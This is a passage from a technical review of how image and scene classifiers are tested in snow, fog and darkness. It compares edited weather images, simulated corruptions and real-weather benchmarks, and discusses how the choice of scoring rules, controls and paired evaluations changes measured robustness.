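| FLUX.1 Kontext | 73.9 | 92.5 | 17.6 | 62.6 |
| imgaug | 61.7 | 8.3 | 15.8 | 26.3 |
| albumentations | 64.2 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 24.2 |
| real photographs | 99.2 | 91.7 | 100 | 96.0 |

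The best editor's acceptance rate is 3.6 times that of the better library overall, but the ratio varies from about 1.5 for fog to 6 for night and 11 for snow. Lowering the contrast is enough to produce much of the effect of fog. Still, one judge rejected a foggy picture from albumentations because the foreground had faded about as much as the distant buildings, which also happens with ImageNet-C's fog. Snow from albumentations left one scene badly overexposed, with no snow on the ground or the roofs.

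Qwen's snow scored higher than real snow by only one judgement out of 120. The comparison is also uneven, because the jury saw the real photographs without a clear version and judged only whether the weather looked real. Ruck and colleagues suggest that some real photographs show only light or patchy snow, while the editors may produce more pronounced weather. If so, a test built from such edits would exaggerate how much an ordinary winter day affects a classifier.

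The judges often disagreed. Gemini accepted only 44% of the edited pictures, compared with 72% for GPT-4o and 76% for Claude, but it accepted more of the real photographs (99%) than either. It may have detected flaws that the others missed. With Gemini as the only judge, Qwen's acceptance rate falls to 85% and both libraries' rates fall to 1.3%. The four editors stay in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. Gemini did not favor Google's own editor, accepting 65% of its snowy pictures when the jury's average was 86%.

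No people judged the edited pictures. Ruck and colleagues cite a survey in which model scores for edited images correlated well with human ratings (roughly 0.72 to 0.94), but they warn that this may not hold for weather edits. They argue that human judges would be too slow for repeated checks of many methods. That is a fair reason to leave people out of routine checks, but the study had only 960 edited pictures, and even a few hundred human judgements would have shown whether Gemini or the more lenient models agreed more closely with people.

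### Distance from real bad weather

As a second check, the researchers converted the pictures into lists of numbers with CLIP and with DINOv3. For each condition $k$ they computed the average $\mu_k$ and the covariance $\Sigma_k$ of real ACDC photographs, and then measured how far an edited picture $x$ lay from them:

$$d_k(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k)}, \qquad d_{\text{rel}}(x) = d_k(x) - d_0(x)$$

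The first formula, the Mahalanobis distance, gives less weight to differences in directions where real snowy photographs vary a lot. The second subtracts the distance $d_0$ to bad-weather photographs in general, so features common to all road pictures largely cancel out. A lower result means a closer match to the condition.

With CLIP, the average distance was between 46 and 100 for the four editors, 202 for imgaug and 300 for albumentations. The editors therefore did better on both measures. Real photographs held back from the calculation scored between 0.2 and 3.2, but they came from the same dataset as the reference photographs, so an edited picture of a different scene could hardly score as low.

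The two measures give conflicting results for night. The best night edits had a distance of 130, compared with 6 for the best snow and 15 for the best fog, but the jury accepted 96% of the night pictures from Qwen and Gemini. FLUX.1 Kontext made some scenes almost completely black, and a few of these unusable pictures measured as closer to real nights than well-lit scenes that all three judges had accepted. Ruck and colleagues conclude that CLIP and DINOv3 respond too strongly to overall brightness and colour.

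The editing instructions could also explain the large distance. They called for an "evening/twilight atmosphere" with objects still clearly visible, so the editors may have produced dusk, while ACDC's pictures show night. The distance would then partly reflect a real difference in lighting, and a classifier tested on the edited pictures would seem better at night than it is. Comparing the brightness of the edited and real pictures would be an easy check.

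### What else the editor changed

Three language models sorted the judges' written reasons for 1,036 picture rejections. The table shows the results as percentages. The reasons for the few remaining rejections were unclear.

| Condition | Looked unreal | Scene content changed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| fog | 88.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| snow | 70.3 | 12.4 | 15.5 |
| night | 79.9 | 4.6 | 14.1 |

The two libraries account for 69% of all rejections, so these figures mostly reflect their faults. The libraries can make a picture look artificial, but they don't move or remove buildings. Qwen received only 25 rejections, but two thirds of them were solely for changed content. In one foggy picture, it removed a black car and a white van that the fog should only have dimmed. Changed content was reported in about 7% of all judgements of its snow pictures.

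Removing cars from a street image affects a scene classifier more than a classifier that identifies traffic lights, because cars are part of the evidence for "street". A realistic edit can therefore be a worse test than an artificial-looking one if nobody notices that the cars are gone. Someone building a weather test could have the editor make several versions of each street image and keep one in which a person has checked that nothing is missing.

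### Snow that changes the correct label

Even a perfect edit can make the original label wrong. Places365 has several classes that depend on snow or ice, as well as classes for the same land without it. *MOS* (2021), a paper on detecting images unlike the training data, picked 50 Places categories that do not overlap with ImageNet's. Eight of them need snow or ice: snowfield, ski slope, igloo, glacier, iceberg, ice floe, ice shelf and crevasse. The list also includes wild field, hayfield, wheat field and forest path, which do not.

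The effect of heavy snow on the correct label depends on the class:

| Original label | After heavy snow |
|---|---|
| street, forest path | still correct |
| field (wild), mountain | "snowfield" or "mountain snowy" may be correct |
| wheat field, hayfield, vegetable garden | the snow may hide the crop, so nobody can tell which it is |
| ski slope, snowfield, igloo | still correct, but the edit changes little |
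| rainforest, desert (sand) | the picture is implausible |

When snow hides the crops, the land is still a wheat field but the picture no longer shows it, so we learn little about the classifier from a wrong answer. Fog and darkness cause the same problem when they hide enough of the scene. Neither makes a new label correct, though, because no Places365 class is defined by fog or night.

Existing labels can't settle whether a snow-covered meadow is a "field" or a "snowfield", because workers checked each picture against only one category at a time. A photograph of a white meadow could have entered the collection under either name, depending on which search found it. Zhou and colleagues observed that near a blurry boundary, "Does it belong to A or B?" is easier to answer than "Does this image belong to A?" People who check edited images should therefore be offered both names, along with "neither"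 and "can't tell".

A similar mistake has already spoiled tests of how well detectors recognise unfamiliar images. These tests need pictures that show none of the classes in the training data. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that in some of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet, more than half of the pictures contain an ImageNet object. A detector that correctly treated such a picture as familiar was marked wrong. A classifier that answers "snowfield" for a snowy field could be marked wrong in the same way.

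### Scoring a snowy field

Suppose an editor covers 100 photographs of wild fields with snow. People who look at the results call 60 of them "snowfield" and 40 "field". The classifier gives these invented answers:

| People's label | Classifier: "field" | Classifier: "snowfield" | Classifier: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| snowfield (60) | 18 | 35 | 7 |
| field (40) | 22 | 10 | 8 |

The classifier answers "field" 40 times, so it makes 60 errors when scored against the original label. It makes 43 errors against the new labels, and 15 if either label counts as correct. The same answers can therefore give error rates that differ by a factor of four, depending on the scoring rule.

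Relabelling the edited pictures comes closest to scoring a classifier on what they show. It requires several people per picture, and they will disagree about thin snow, as the judges of the landscape camera images did. It also changes what the test compares, because most of the snowy pictures now test recognition of snowfields, while the clear ones test recognition of fields. Snowfields may be easier or harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to the edit.

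Accepting several labels takes less work, because people only have to agree on which answers are reasonable. But the snowy version then has two correct answers and the clear one has only one, so snow could appear to improve accuracy. A classifier that calls all white ground "snowfield" would also be marked correct on snowy pictures of fields. Testers should choose the accepted labels before anyone sees the classifier's answers, and they should not accept "ski slope" for a flat meadow without skiers or lifts.

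Leaving out the affected classes takes the least work and gives the clearest figure. But it removes the landscapes for which winter labels are the strongest alternatives, so the result applies to streets, harbours and petrol stations but not to fields and mountains. Researchers also have to exclude whole classes in advance, because dropping single pictures after the classifier fails on them makes the error rate too low.

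A sensible compromise is to base the main result on classes that keep their label in snow, and to report fields and mountains separately with two accepted labels. People would still have to check the edited images in the main group, since an edit can add so much snow that a street no longer looks like a street. They should also check the clear originals, because some Places365 labels are wrong.

### The control edit

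Even when all the labels are right, the editing itself may cause some of the remaining errors. A control edit, in which the same editor redraws each photograph without changing the weather, shows how many.

Here is an invented example. A classifier labels 1,000 photographs correctly before any edit. (At the usual Places365 accuracy of about 54%, this takes roughly 1,850 photographs.) An editor adds snow, and people decide that the original label no longer fits 50 of the results. Of the other 950, the classifier gets 130 wrong, or 13.7%. It also gets 57 of the same 950 wrong after the control edit, which is 6%. The part attributable to snow is

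$$\frac{130}{950} - \frac{57}{950} = \frac{73}{950} \approx 7.7\ \text{percentage points}$$

Without either check, the result would look much worse. If the classifier answered "snowfield" for all 50 excluded pictures, a researcher who kept the original labels would count 180 failures in 1,000, or 18%, and might attribute them all to the snow.

The most doubtful assumption behind the subtraction is that the control edit disturbs the picture as much as the snow edit does. Covering roads, roofs and trees with snow changes far more pixels than redrawing them as they were, so the control probably causes too few errors. If the disturbance from the snow edit alone caused errors on 9% of the pictures, only 4.7 points would be due to snow. A stricter control would repaint the same surfaces with something harmless, such as fresh asphalt and new roof tiles, but this could also remove evidence that the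 classifier needs.

The calculation also assumes that the effects of snow and editing add together. If each caused failures independently, some pictures would fail for both reasons, and snow alone would account for 8.2% instead of 7.7%. That difference is small, but snow and editing could also reinforce each other, for example if the editor's smooth textures made a snowy road look more like a ski slope. Another assumption is that the people who excluded the 50 pictures did so without knowing the classifier's answers.

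Visible flaws may not account for all of the 6%. Some photographs have two labels with nearly equal scores, and almost any change to the pixels will switch which one scores higher. The control also removes these cases from the estimate, if the snow edit would have switched them equally often.

Chance adds its own uncertainty. If $b$ pictures fail only in snow and $c$ fail only after the control edit, the 95% margin of error for $n$ pictures is about

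$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If 40 pictures fail after both edits, then $b=90$ and $c=17$, and the estimate is 7.7 points, give or take 2.1. If no pictures failed after both, the margin would be 2.8 points. A test with 100 pictures would have a margin of at least 5 points, which is too wide to measure an effect of this size.

### Keeping the two answers together

The margin of error depends on which pictures failed, and two accuracy figures don't reveal that. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, work out what else researchers lose when they publish only totals. They sort each pair of answers, before and after a change to the picture, into five groups:

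- correct, then wrong (a harmful flip, $h$)
- wrong, then correct (a correction, $r$)
- wrong both times with the same label ($s$)
- wrong both times with different labels ($w$)
- correct both times ($k$)

The drop in accuracy is $h-r$, and the share of pictures whose label changes is $h+r+w$. In the earlier example of 400 streets, snow caused 60 harmful flips and 20 corrections, a drop of 10 points. Another 160 streets were wrong both times. If 100 of those switched from one wrong label to another, perhaps from "crosswalk" to "ski slope", the label changed on 45% of the streets. These 100 switches don't affect accuracy, but a switch to a winter label is the kind of evidence someone testing for a snow shortcut would look for. For Places365 classifiers, this group can be large.

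Pairing also matters for systems that act only on confident answers. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a system accepts answers with a confidence of 0.8 or above. It first labels two pictures correctly, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, so it accepts only the first answer. After the change, one answer is correct with a confidence of 0.6 and the other is wrong with 0.8. If the wrong answer belongs to the first picture, the system now accepts an error on a picture it had labelled correctly and confidently. If it belongs to the second, the system no longer accepts its correct answer for the first picture, and it accepts an error on the second, which it had previously set aside. Both cases give the same accuracy and the same counts in all five groups, so only a record for each picture can distinguish them.

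These records can also help researchers choose which real-world tests to run. Wei and colleagues applied nine kinds of corruption to 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For each classifier, they took the pictures it had labelled correctly and ranked them by its average confidence in the right label under corruption. They then looked at results for photographs of the same pictures shown on a screen or printed on paper. Averaged over 44 classifiers, the lowest-ranked 20% of the pictures included 67% of the failures on mild screen photographs and 45% on mild prints. When the pictures were ranked by confidence on the clean versions instead, the figures were 58% and 36%. Swapping the corruption scores among pictures of the same class made the ranking worse, so the scores contained information about individual pictures.

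The screen and print photographs varied how the images were captured but did not include snowfall on a real street. Still, the same procedure could reduce the work of a winter survey. Researchers could edit snow into 1,000 summer street photographs, rank the places by the classifier's confidence, and return in January to the 200 where the classifier seems most likely to fail. They should also visit some places chosen at random to find errors the ranking missed.

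### Estimating the effect without editing

Real bad weather and darkness usually change a photograph in several ways at once. A night photograph is often blurred and noisy as well as dark, so an edit that only darkens the street leaves out some of the effects of night. In *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024) propose a way to estimate the effect of a single cause from ordinary photographs in which several causes vary together.

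The quantity they estimate is the average causal effect of a factor $V$, such as lighting, on a performance measure $M$, such as accuracy:

$$\text{ACE} = \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V=\tilde v)] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V=v)]$$

The notation $do(V=\tilde v)$ means setting the lighting to $\tilde v in every picture, rather than selecting the pictures that already have it. An ideal night edit would do this. With unedited photographs, researchers first draw a diagram of which factors influence which, then use it to decide what to hold constant.

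Suppose, with invented figures, that a collection contains streets and forests:

| Place | Accuracy, day | Accuracy, night | Share of day photographs | Share of night photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| street | 70% | 55% | 40% | 90% |
| forest | 50% | 35% | 60% | 10% |

Night lowers accuracy by 15 points in both kinds of place. Overall accuracy drops only 5 points, from 58% by day to 53% at night, because forests are harder to label and people seldom photograph them at night. Comparing night with day separately for each kind of place gives the right answer. Holding ISO constant as well would be a mistake, because the camera raises it in the dark and the resulting noise is part of the effect of night.

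Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on images for which they could determine the true effects. They generated ten random diagrams, each with arrows between five ImageNet-C corruptions showing where the strength of one could influence the strength of another, and applied the resulting combinations to ImageNet photographs. For three networks, the estimated effects differed from the true ones by less than one percentage point on average. Adding or removing up to four arrows in the diagram raised the average error by less than half a percentage point.

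They also found that the effect of a corruption depends on which other corruptions are present. Impulse noise, which scatters black and white dots over the picture, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 29 points when it was the only corruption, but by 7 and 12 points in two of the mixtures. One likely reason is that the other corruptions had already caused the network to mislabel many of the mixed pictures. The effect of snow at noon may therefore be a poor guide to its effect at dusk, so a test should include edits that combine snow and dusk.

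These experiments didn't test snow or fog, and the researchers knew every factor that influenced the pictures. The trials with wrong arrows don't show what happens if an important cause is missing from the records. Drenkow and colleagues used simulated data because few public image collections record enough about camera settings. To apply the method to Places365, someone would first have to record the weather, time of day and kind of surroundings for thousands of its photographs.

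## Accuracy on real photographs taken in snow, fog and at night

Real photographs avoid the flaws of simulated weather. The snow lies where it naturally settles, and nobody has to check whether editing has removed a parked car. But a snowy photograph from the web rarely has a matching clear photograph of the same scene. Researchers usually have to compare it with clear photographs of other scenes, and the differences between scenes cause some of the difference in accuracy.

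The best-known tests of this kind use photographs of objects instead of scenes, and most of the networks tested date from 2015 to 2021. The results are no longer good estimates of a current model's error rate, but they are still useful for what they show about measuring the effect of weather.

### OOD-CV and its second version

*OOD-CV* attempts a controlled experiment with web photographs of ten classes of vehicles and furniture. The team searched for each object with words likely to turn up unusual examples, and discarded by hand any photograph that was unusual in more than one way. They sorted the rest into separate test sets for bad weather, unusual surroundings, texture, shape and pose (the angle from which the camera sees the object). Three people also removed training photographs that looked too much like the test photographs.

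In 2021 the team trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 8,532 ordinary photographs of the ten objects and tested it on pictures cropped to the object. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with a much larger test set. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Test photographs | 2021 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 85.2 | 83.9 |
| bad weather | 69.2 | 71.5 |
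| unusual surroundings | 78.7 | 65.1 |
| unusual texture | 76.2 | 67.6 |
| unusual shape | 73.2 | 68.7 |
| unusual pose | 73.8 | 76.1 |
| partly covered object | – | 58.5 |

In 2021, bad weather lowered accuracy by 16 points, more than any other cause. In 2023 it lowered accuracy by 12 points, and only unusual poses had a smaller effect. The weather figure changed very little, but its rank fell because the other photographs became harder, especially those with unusual surroundings. The team had concluded from the first version that the classifier did not rely much on surroundings, but the larger test set does not support this. A loss of 12 to 16 points in bad weather therefore seems fairly reliable for this network, but the ranking of causes depends on which photographs the team happened to find.

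The weather set also contains a different mix of objects from the ordinary set. The larger weather set has 1,282 objects, including 262 aeroplanes but only 12 sofas and 15 dining tables, because furniture is seldom left outdoors in bad weather. Furniture makes up 6% of the weather set and 22% of the ordinary set. If the network is more or less accurate on furniture than on vehicles, the different mix alone changes the gap in accuracy between the two sets. Neither version gives separate figures for snow, rain and fog, although Dünkel and colleagues later sorted the 2021 photographs by weather to compare them with generated pictures.

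Bad weather lowered accuracy more when the object's pose or shape was also unusual. In the 2021 version, weather alone lowered accuracy by 16 points and pose alone by 11, but the two together lowered it by 35. For weather and shape, the figures were 16, 12 and 34. A snowstorm may hide the details that a network needs to recognise a bus from an odd angle. Drenkow and colleagues found the opposite for impulse noise, which did less harm in a mixture.

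Zhao and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size. Swin-T was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs and lost about as much accuracy on the unusual ones. The main limitation for scenes is that the cropping removes most of the white ground and grey sky, the parts of the picture most likely to mislead a scene classifier.

### FOCUS: bad weather in unusual places

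*FOCUS* used whole photographs, collected by searching for ten kinds of animal and vehicle together with phrases such as "in fog" and "at night". Paid workers recorded the time of day, weather and location in each photograph. The paper then tested eight networks, most of them trained on ImageNet. The ten classes cover 226 ImageNet labels, and any label within the right class counted as correct, such as any breed of dog for a photograph of a dog.

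For each property $a$, such as weather, the researchers calculated a gap:

$$G_a = \text{accuracy where } a \text{ is common} - \text{accuracy where } a \text{ is uncommon}$$

Rain, falling snow and fog counted as uncommon weather. The table shows the gaps in percentage points for four of the networks.

| Network | Night | Rain, snow or fog | Unusual location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 | 23 | 20 |
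| EfficientNet-b7 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| ViT-B/16 | 11 | 17 | 19 |
| CLIP | 0 | 17 | 15 |

Bad weather reduced accuracy more than darkness did for all eight networks. CLIP was as accurate at night as by day, but its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points in bad weather. The bad-weather result mostly reflects the effect of fog, which appears in more than half of the bad-weather photographs.

These gaps overlap, because one photograph can be unusual in several ways. Of the 986 photographs with bad weather, 495 (50%) also show an unusual location, compared with 25% of the other photographs. If an unusual location lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 19 points wherever it occurs, the extra unusual locations account for about 5 points of the 23-point gap for bad weather, leaving 18 for the weather. This correction may be too large for snow. FOCUS records snow on the ground as a location, so subtracting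 the effect of location can also subtract part of the effect of winter.

Some classes even seemed easier at night than by day. Chance is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that bad weather, which occurs mostly in the daytime photographs, lowers daytime accuracy. Six of the ten classes have between 45 and 72 night photographs each, so the night accuracy for any one of them is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way. Only about 5% of the daytime photographs can show bad weather, and a loss of 23 points on those would lower the daytime average by about one point.

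### CODaN: trained by day, tested at night

*Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (2021), by Lengyel, Garg and colleagues, reports a much larger drop in accuracy at night. Their dataset, Common Objects Day and Night (CODaN), has ten classes, each with 1,000 daytime photographs for training, and 300 daytime and 300 night photographs for testing. ResNet-18, a small network, correctly labelled 80.4% of the daytime test photographs and 48.3% of the night ones, averaged over three training runs.

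This baseline was already partly prepared for the dark, because the training software randomly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of the photographs. Without these changes, accuracy was 79.0% by day and 36.0% at night.

The loss of 32 points is nearly three times the largest night gap in FOCUS. One likely reason is that ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 daytime photographs, while the networks in the FOCUS test were trained on over a million, a few of them dark. The night photographs in the two datasets also differ. A web search for "car at night" tends to return well-exposed photographs, with the car under a street lamp. CODaN draws on ImageNet, COCO and ExDark, the low-light collection by Loh and Chan, and most of its night photographs presumably come from ExDark.

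CODaN's day and night photographs may therefore differ in their source as well as their light. Zeng and colleagues showed that a network can usually identify which collection a photograph came from, so a classifier may lose accuracy simply because the pictures come from an unfamiliar collection. Lengyel and colleagues tested the effect of light separately. They rendered computer models of ten kinds of object under lamps of different strength and colour, keeping everything else the same. A ResNet-18 trained under normal light became less accurate as the lighting moved further from normal. In the dark renderings, the average values inside the network shifted at every layer, which fits the explanation that a network's stored statistics are a poor match for dark images. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 32-point loss on CODaN comes from light.

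### What else changes with the weather

Differences in object distance can make the measured effect of bad weather too large or too small. OOD-CV resizes each cropped object to 224 by 224 pixels, so a boat 40 pixels wide becomes blurry in any weather. If the boats photographed in fog tend to be farther from the camera than those photographed in clear weather, errors caused by this blur will be attributed to fog. In very dense fog, only near objects are visible, so the photographs may show larger objects than usual and make the effect of fog look smaller.

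Differences in image quality are harder to sort out, because snow, fog or night causes only some of them. Noise from a high ISO setting is part of the effect of night, but flaws caused by a cheaper phone, heavier compression or a careless crop are not. Dünkel and colleagues attributed part of the low accuracy on OOD-CV's weather photographs to such flaws.

Tests built from web searches are probably easier than images from a security camera, which records whatever is in front of it. Someone who posts a photograph of a deer in fog has probably chosen one in which the deer is visible. The search engine then has to match it to the word "deer", and the person checking the label has to recognise the animal. These steps filter out photographs in which fog hides the deer. In an extreme case, VGG was more accurate on the 246 snowy ImageNet pictures found by Santurkar and colleagues than on the rest.

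Fixed cameras avoid most of these problems. The landscape cameras studied by Kosmala and colleagues recorded the same view from the same distance throughout the year, and nobody chose a subject. Researchers could compare the labels a scene classifier gives to photographs from the last day before a snowfall and the first day after it. The number of cameras would limit the number of places, but each place would have its own clear photograph for comparison.

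### Does simulated damage predict natural errors?

Collecting real photographs is slow, so it is useful to know whether a classifier that does well on simulated damage also does well outdoors. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). The simulated conditions included 38 corruptions, among them snow and fog, as well as adversarial noise and pictures redrawn in artistic styles. The natural conditions used unaltered photographs and video frames.

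Like the relative corruption error, their main measure separates a model's robustness from its general accuracy. Taori and colleagues fit a curve $\beta$ to the models that had no special training. The curve gives the accuracy on unfamiliar photographs that one would expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a model $f$ achieves beyond that:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

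Most models had almost no effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's, a model's accuracy could be predicted nearly perfectly from its ordinary accuracy. Models trained to resist simulated damage mostly fell on the same curve as the others. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more photographs, but their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 1 to 2 points. Another model trained on 300 million photographs was slightly below the curve.

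Effective robustness can also be misleading. Models trained against adversarial noise scored 6.7 points above the curve on a test that uses the worst frame in a short video clip. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary version. Their accuracy dropped less because it was lower to begin with. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for an improvement in both effective robustness and plain accuracy.

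"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" concludes that robustness to simulated changes is at best a weak guide to robustness to natural ones. None of its natural tests is about weather. Their photographs came from new collections, showed household objects from odd angles, or were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

### Simulated snow against real snow on the road

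Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, did use real weather, and they reached a more hopeful conclusion. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and scored each one both on Cityscapes photographs damaged with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC photographs taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night. They then calculated the correlation between the two scores across networks. A correlation of 1 means that the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

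| Simulated | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| average of all 15 corruptions | all of ACDC | 0.76 |
| snow | snow | 0.87 |
| frost | fog | 0.68 |
| fog | fog | 0.35 |
| brightness | night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues consider simulated damage a reliable stand-in for real conditions overall, except for fog and night. The exception for night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. The exception for fog is consistent with the fact that ImageNet-C's fog does not vary with distance. Simulated frost was a better guide to real fog than simulated fog was. The strong result for snow is more surprising, because the simulated flakes leave the road bare. Apparently, a corruption can rank networks correctly without looking much like the real condition.

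*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same strong correlation, but it adds little independent support because its comparison also uses Cityscapes networks, severity 3 and ACDC.

### Why the two studies disagree

The scores in the road study are raw, with no correction for how good each network is in clear weather. A better network tends to do better on everything, and this alone can produce a high correlation. Here are four invented networks:

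| Network | Clear | Simulated snow | Real snow | Loss, simulated | Loss, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 42 | 29 | 18 | 31 |
| B | 66 | 44 | 39 | 22 | 27 |
| C | 72 | 50 | 39 | 22 | 33 |
| D | 78 | 60 | 49 | 18 | 29 |

Across the four networks, scores in simulated and real snow have a correlation of 0.91. The drops in score caused by simulated and real snow have a correlation of exactly 0, so a network's drop in simulated snow can't be used to predict its drop in real snow. Someone who only wants the best network for winter would be right to pick D from the simulated test, but could also have picked it from the scores on clear photographs.

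General accuracy can't fully explain the road study's results, though, because it should also have raised the correlations for fog and night, which are low. Some of the agreement on snow may therefore be real. Correcting the scores for clear-weather accuracy, as Taori and colleagues did, would show how much of it is.

The kind of shift differs too. Cityscapes and ACDC both show European streets from a moving car, so weather and darkness are the main differences between them. A weather simulation might predict the effect of those differences, but it is much less likely to predict the effect of a chair lying upside down on a bed.

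The choice of networks also matters. Many of the models Taori and colleagues tested had been specially trained on altered pictures, which can raise a score on simulated images without improving anything else, as Laugros and colleagues found with the noise-trained ANT. Agnihotri and colleagues compared different designs trained on the same street scenes. The task may matter too, because a segmentation score falls gradually as more pixels are labelled wrongly, while a classifier's answer for a photograph is either right or wrong.

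The two findings are therefore compatible. Simulated snow seems a fair way to rank street segmentation networks, but simulated fog and brightness are poor ones. A good score on any of these tests does not guarantee good results on photographs that are unfamiliar in other ways. No one has yet made this comparison for scene classifiers. It would require scoring each of a few dozen classifiers on clear, simulated winter and real winter photographs.

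### Vision-language models in 2026

Recent tests have shifted to models that combine images and language. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) audited 22 such models, including CLIP, versions of CLIP trained to resist adversarial noise, SigLIP2, PaLiGemma2 and BLIP2. Only part of the audit uses real photographs, and none of it measures weather separately, although the paper's full title includes the phrase "natural semantic variation".

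Researchers tested image classifiers on generated pictures of ten kinds of animal, including some in fog. They started with 20 prompts per animal, and a search program combined and altered these over eight rounds, keeping the prompts whose pictures a classifier most often mislabelled. One prompt asked for two green dogs in clothes, stretching on a foggy day. CLIP labelled 38% of the resulting pictures correctly. This is a worst-case figure, and fog is only one of several odd things in such a picture, so the result is very weak evidence of how accurately CLIP classifies photographs taken in ordinary fog.

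The real photographs in the audit reveal more about the effects of making classifiers noise-resistant than about the effects of weather. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 had failed on them, the noise-resistant versions of CLIP scored 34%, below the ordinary versions. They also did worse than the ordinary versions on photographs of objects with misleading words stuck to them. In 2020, Dunn and colleagues similarly found that protecting classifiers against pixel noise made them easier to fool with changes of shape and setting. In the audit, SigLIP2 did best in almost every test.

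### Driving questions in real fog, snow and sleet

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tests models on driving scenes recorded in real bad weather. It has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about some 1,300 moments from K-Radar, a collection of road recordings. Each model receives the camera picture together with images made from laser and radar measurements. In some questions, the model must judge whether an object is fully, partly or not at all visible to one of the three sensors. The table gives the percentage of these questions answered correctly. Guessing would score about 33%.

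| Model | Normal | Rain | Sleet | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (version of November 2025) | 39.6 | 39.1 | 53.6 | 48.2 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 56.2 | 52.1 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (February 2025) | 41.6 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 44.1 | 34.8 |
| DriveLMM-o1 (2025, built for driving) | 35.8 | 31.8 | 38.4 | 34.9 | 28.5 |

Yan and colleagues' results are mixed, although they describe a clear gap between normal and bad weather. All four models did slightly worse in rain, but GPT-5 was 14 points better in sleet than in normal weather, and Gemini did best in fog. Differences in the mix of correct answers probably explain some of this. More objects are partly or completely hidden in sleet, so a model that tends to answer "partly" scores higher there even if its vision is no better. A fair comparison would need the same mix of correct answers in every kind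 of weather.

The labels are another weak point because three AI models wrote and refined them before people checked them. One of those models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also tested on them and scored well above GPT-5. The published table also lists the same five weather figures for two models, so at least one of those rows must be wrong.

GPT-5 and Gemini were better at choosing a cautious action than at identifying the main hazard. When asked what a car should do in poor visibility, GPT-5 chose the cautious action 92% of the time and Gemini almost always did. GPT-5 identified the most dangerous object or area in 53% of cases, and Gemini did so in 68%.

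Yan and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on other driving questions. Simulated darkness lowered its accuracy on questions about what is in the picture from 42.8% to 36.2%, while simulated fog, rain and snow each lowered it by less than 3 points. On real photographs from another set of questions, it scored 64% at night and 56% in rain. That set has no daytime score, so these figures don't show how much night or rain lowered its accuracy. Neither this study nor the April audit tests whether a model can name the kind of place, though that question would be simple to add.

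### Finding weak slices without weather labels

All of these tests require someone to name the conditions first. If the test photographs have no weather labels, a second classifier can supply them. *FOCUS* trained one to tag ImageNet photographs, and its weather tags matched people's 71% of the time. But tagging can reveal problems only in the conditions someone has listed, so a scene classifier might do badly on wet roads at dusk without anyone knowing.

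In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) try to describe such failures in ordinary sentences. Their method needs a trained model, a set of photographs and a long list of candidate sentences, such as "an image taken at night" or "an image with water on the road", but no correct labels. The software splits the photographs into an easy and a hard group according to the model's confidence. It converts them into lists of numbers with OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP, and clusters similar photographs within each group. It then measures how well each sentence matches each cluster.

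The best-matching sentence is often useless. For a hard cluster of streets at night it might be "a street", which is equally true of streets the model handles well. So the software finds the most similar easy cluster and subtracts its matches:

$$d = v_{\text{hard}} - v_{\text{easy}}$$

Here each $v$ lists one cluster's match scores with all the sentences. Suppose "a street" scores 0.30 for both clusters, while "taken at night" scores 0.28 for the hard cluster and 0.18 for the easy one. The difference is 0 for "a street" and 0.10 for "taken at night", so the software reports "taken at night".

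To check the output, Csurka and colleagues used correct labels to work out which sentences really describe failures. A sentence $s$ qualifies if the model's average score on matching photographs is low enough:

$$\omega_s < \omega_{\text{average}} - \beta$$

where $\beta$ is a margin that the user sets. They tried the method on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. On ACDC, the sentences about night, evening and dusk qualified, but those about fog, rain and snow did not. The software often reported fog and rain anyway, and these counted as false alarms.

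Calling them false alarms is a little harsh, because the formula uses the average over ACDC, where most photographs show bad weather or darkness. Night photographs are so much harder than the rest that they lower the average and make fog look normal. In two other sets of road photographs, WildDash 2 and the India Driving Dataset, fog and rain did count as weaknesses. Since the result depends on which other photographs are in the set, someone testing a scene classifier would do better to compare each slice with clear daylight.

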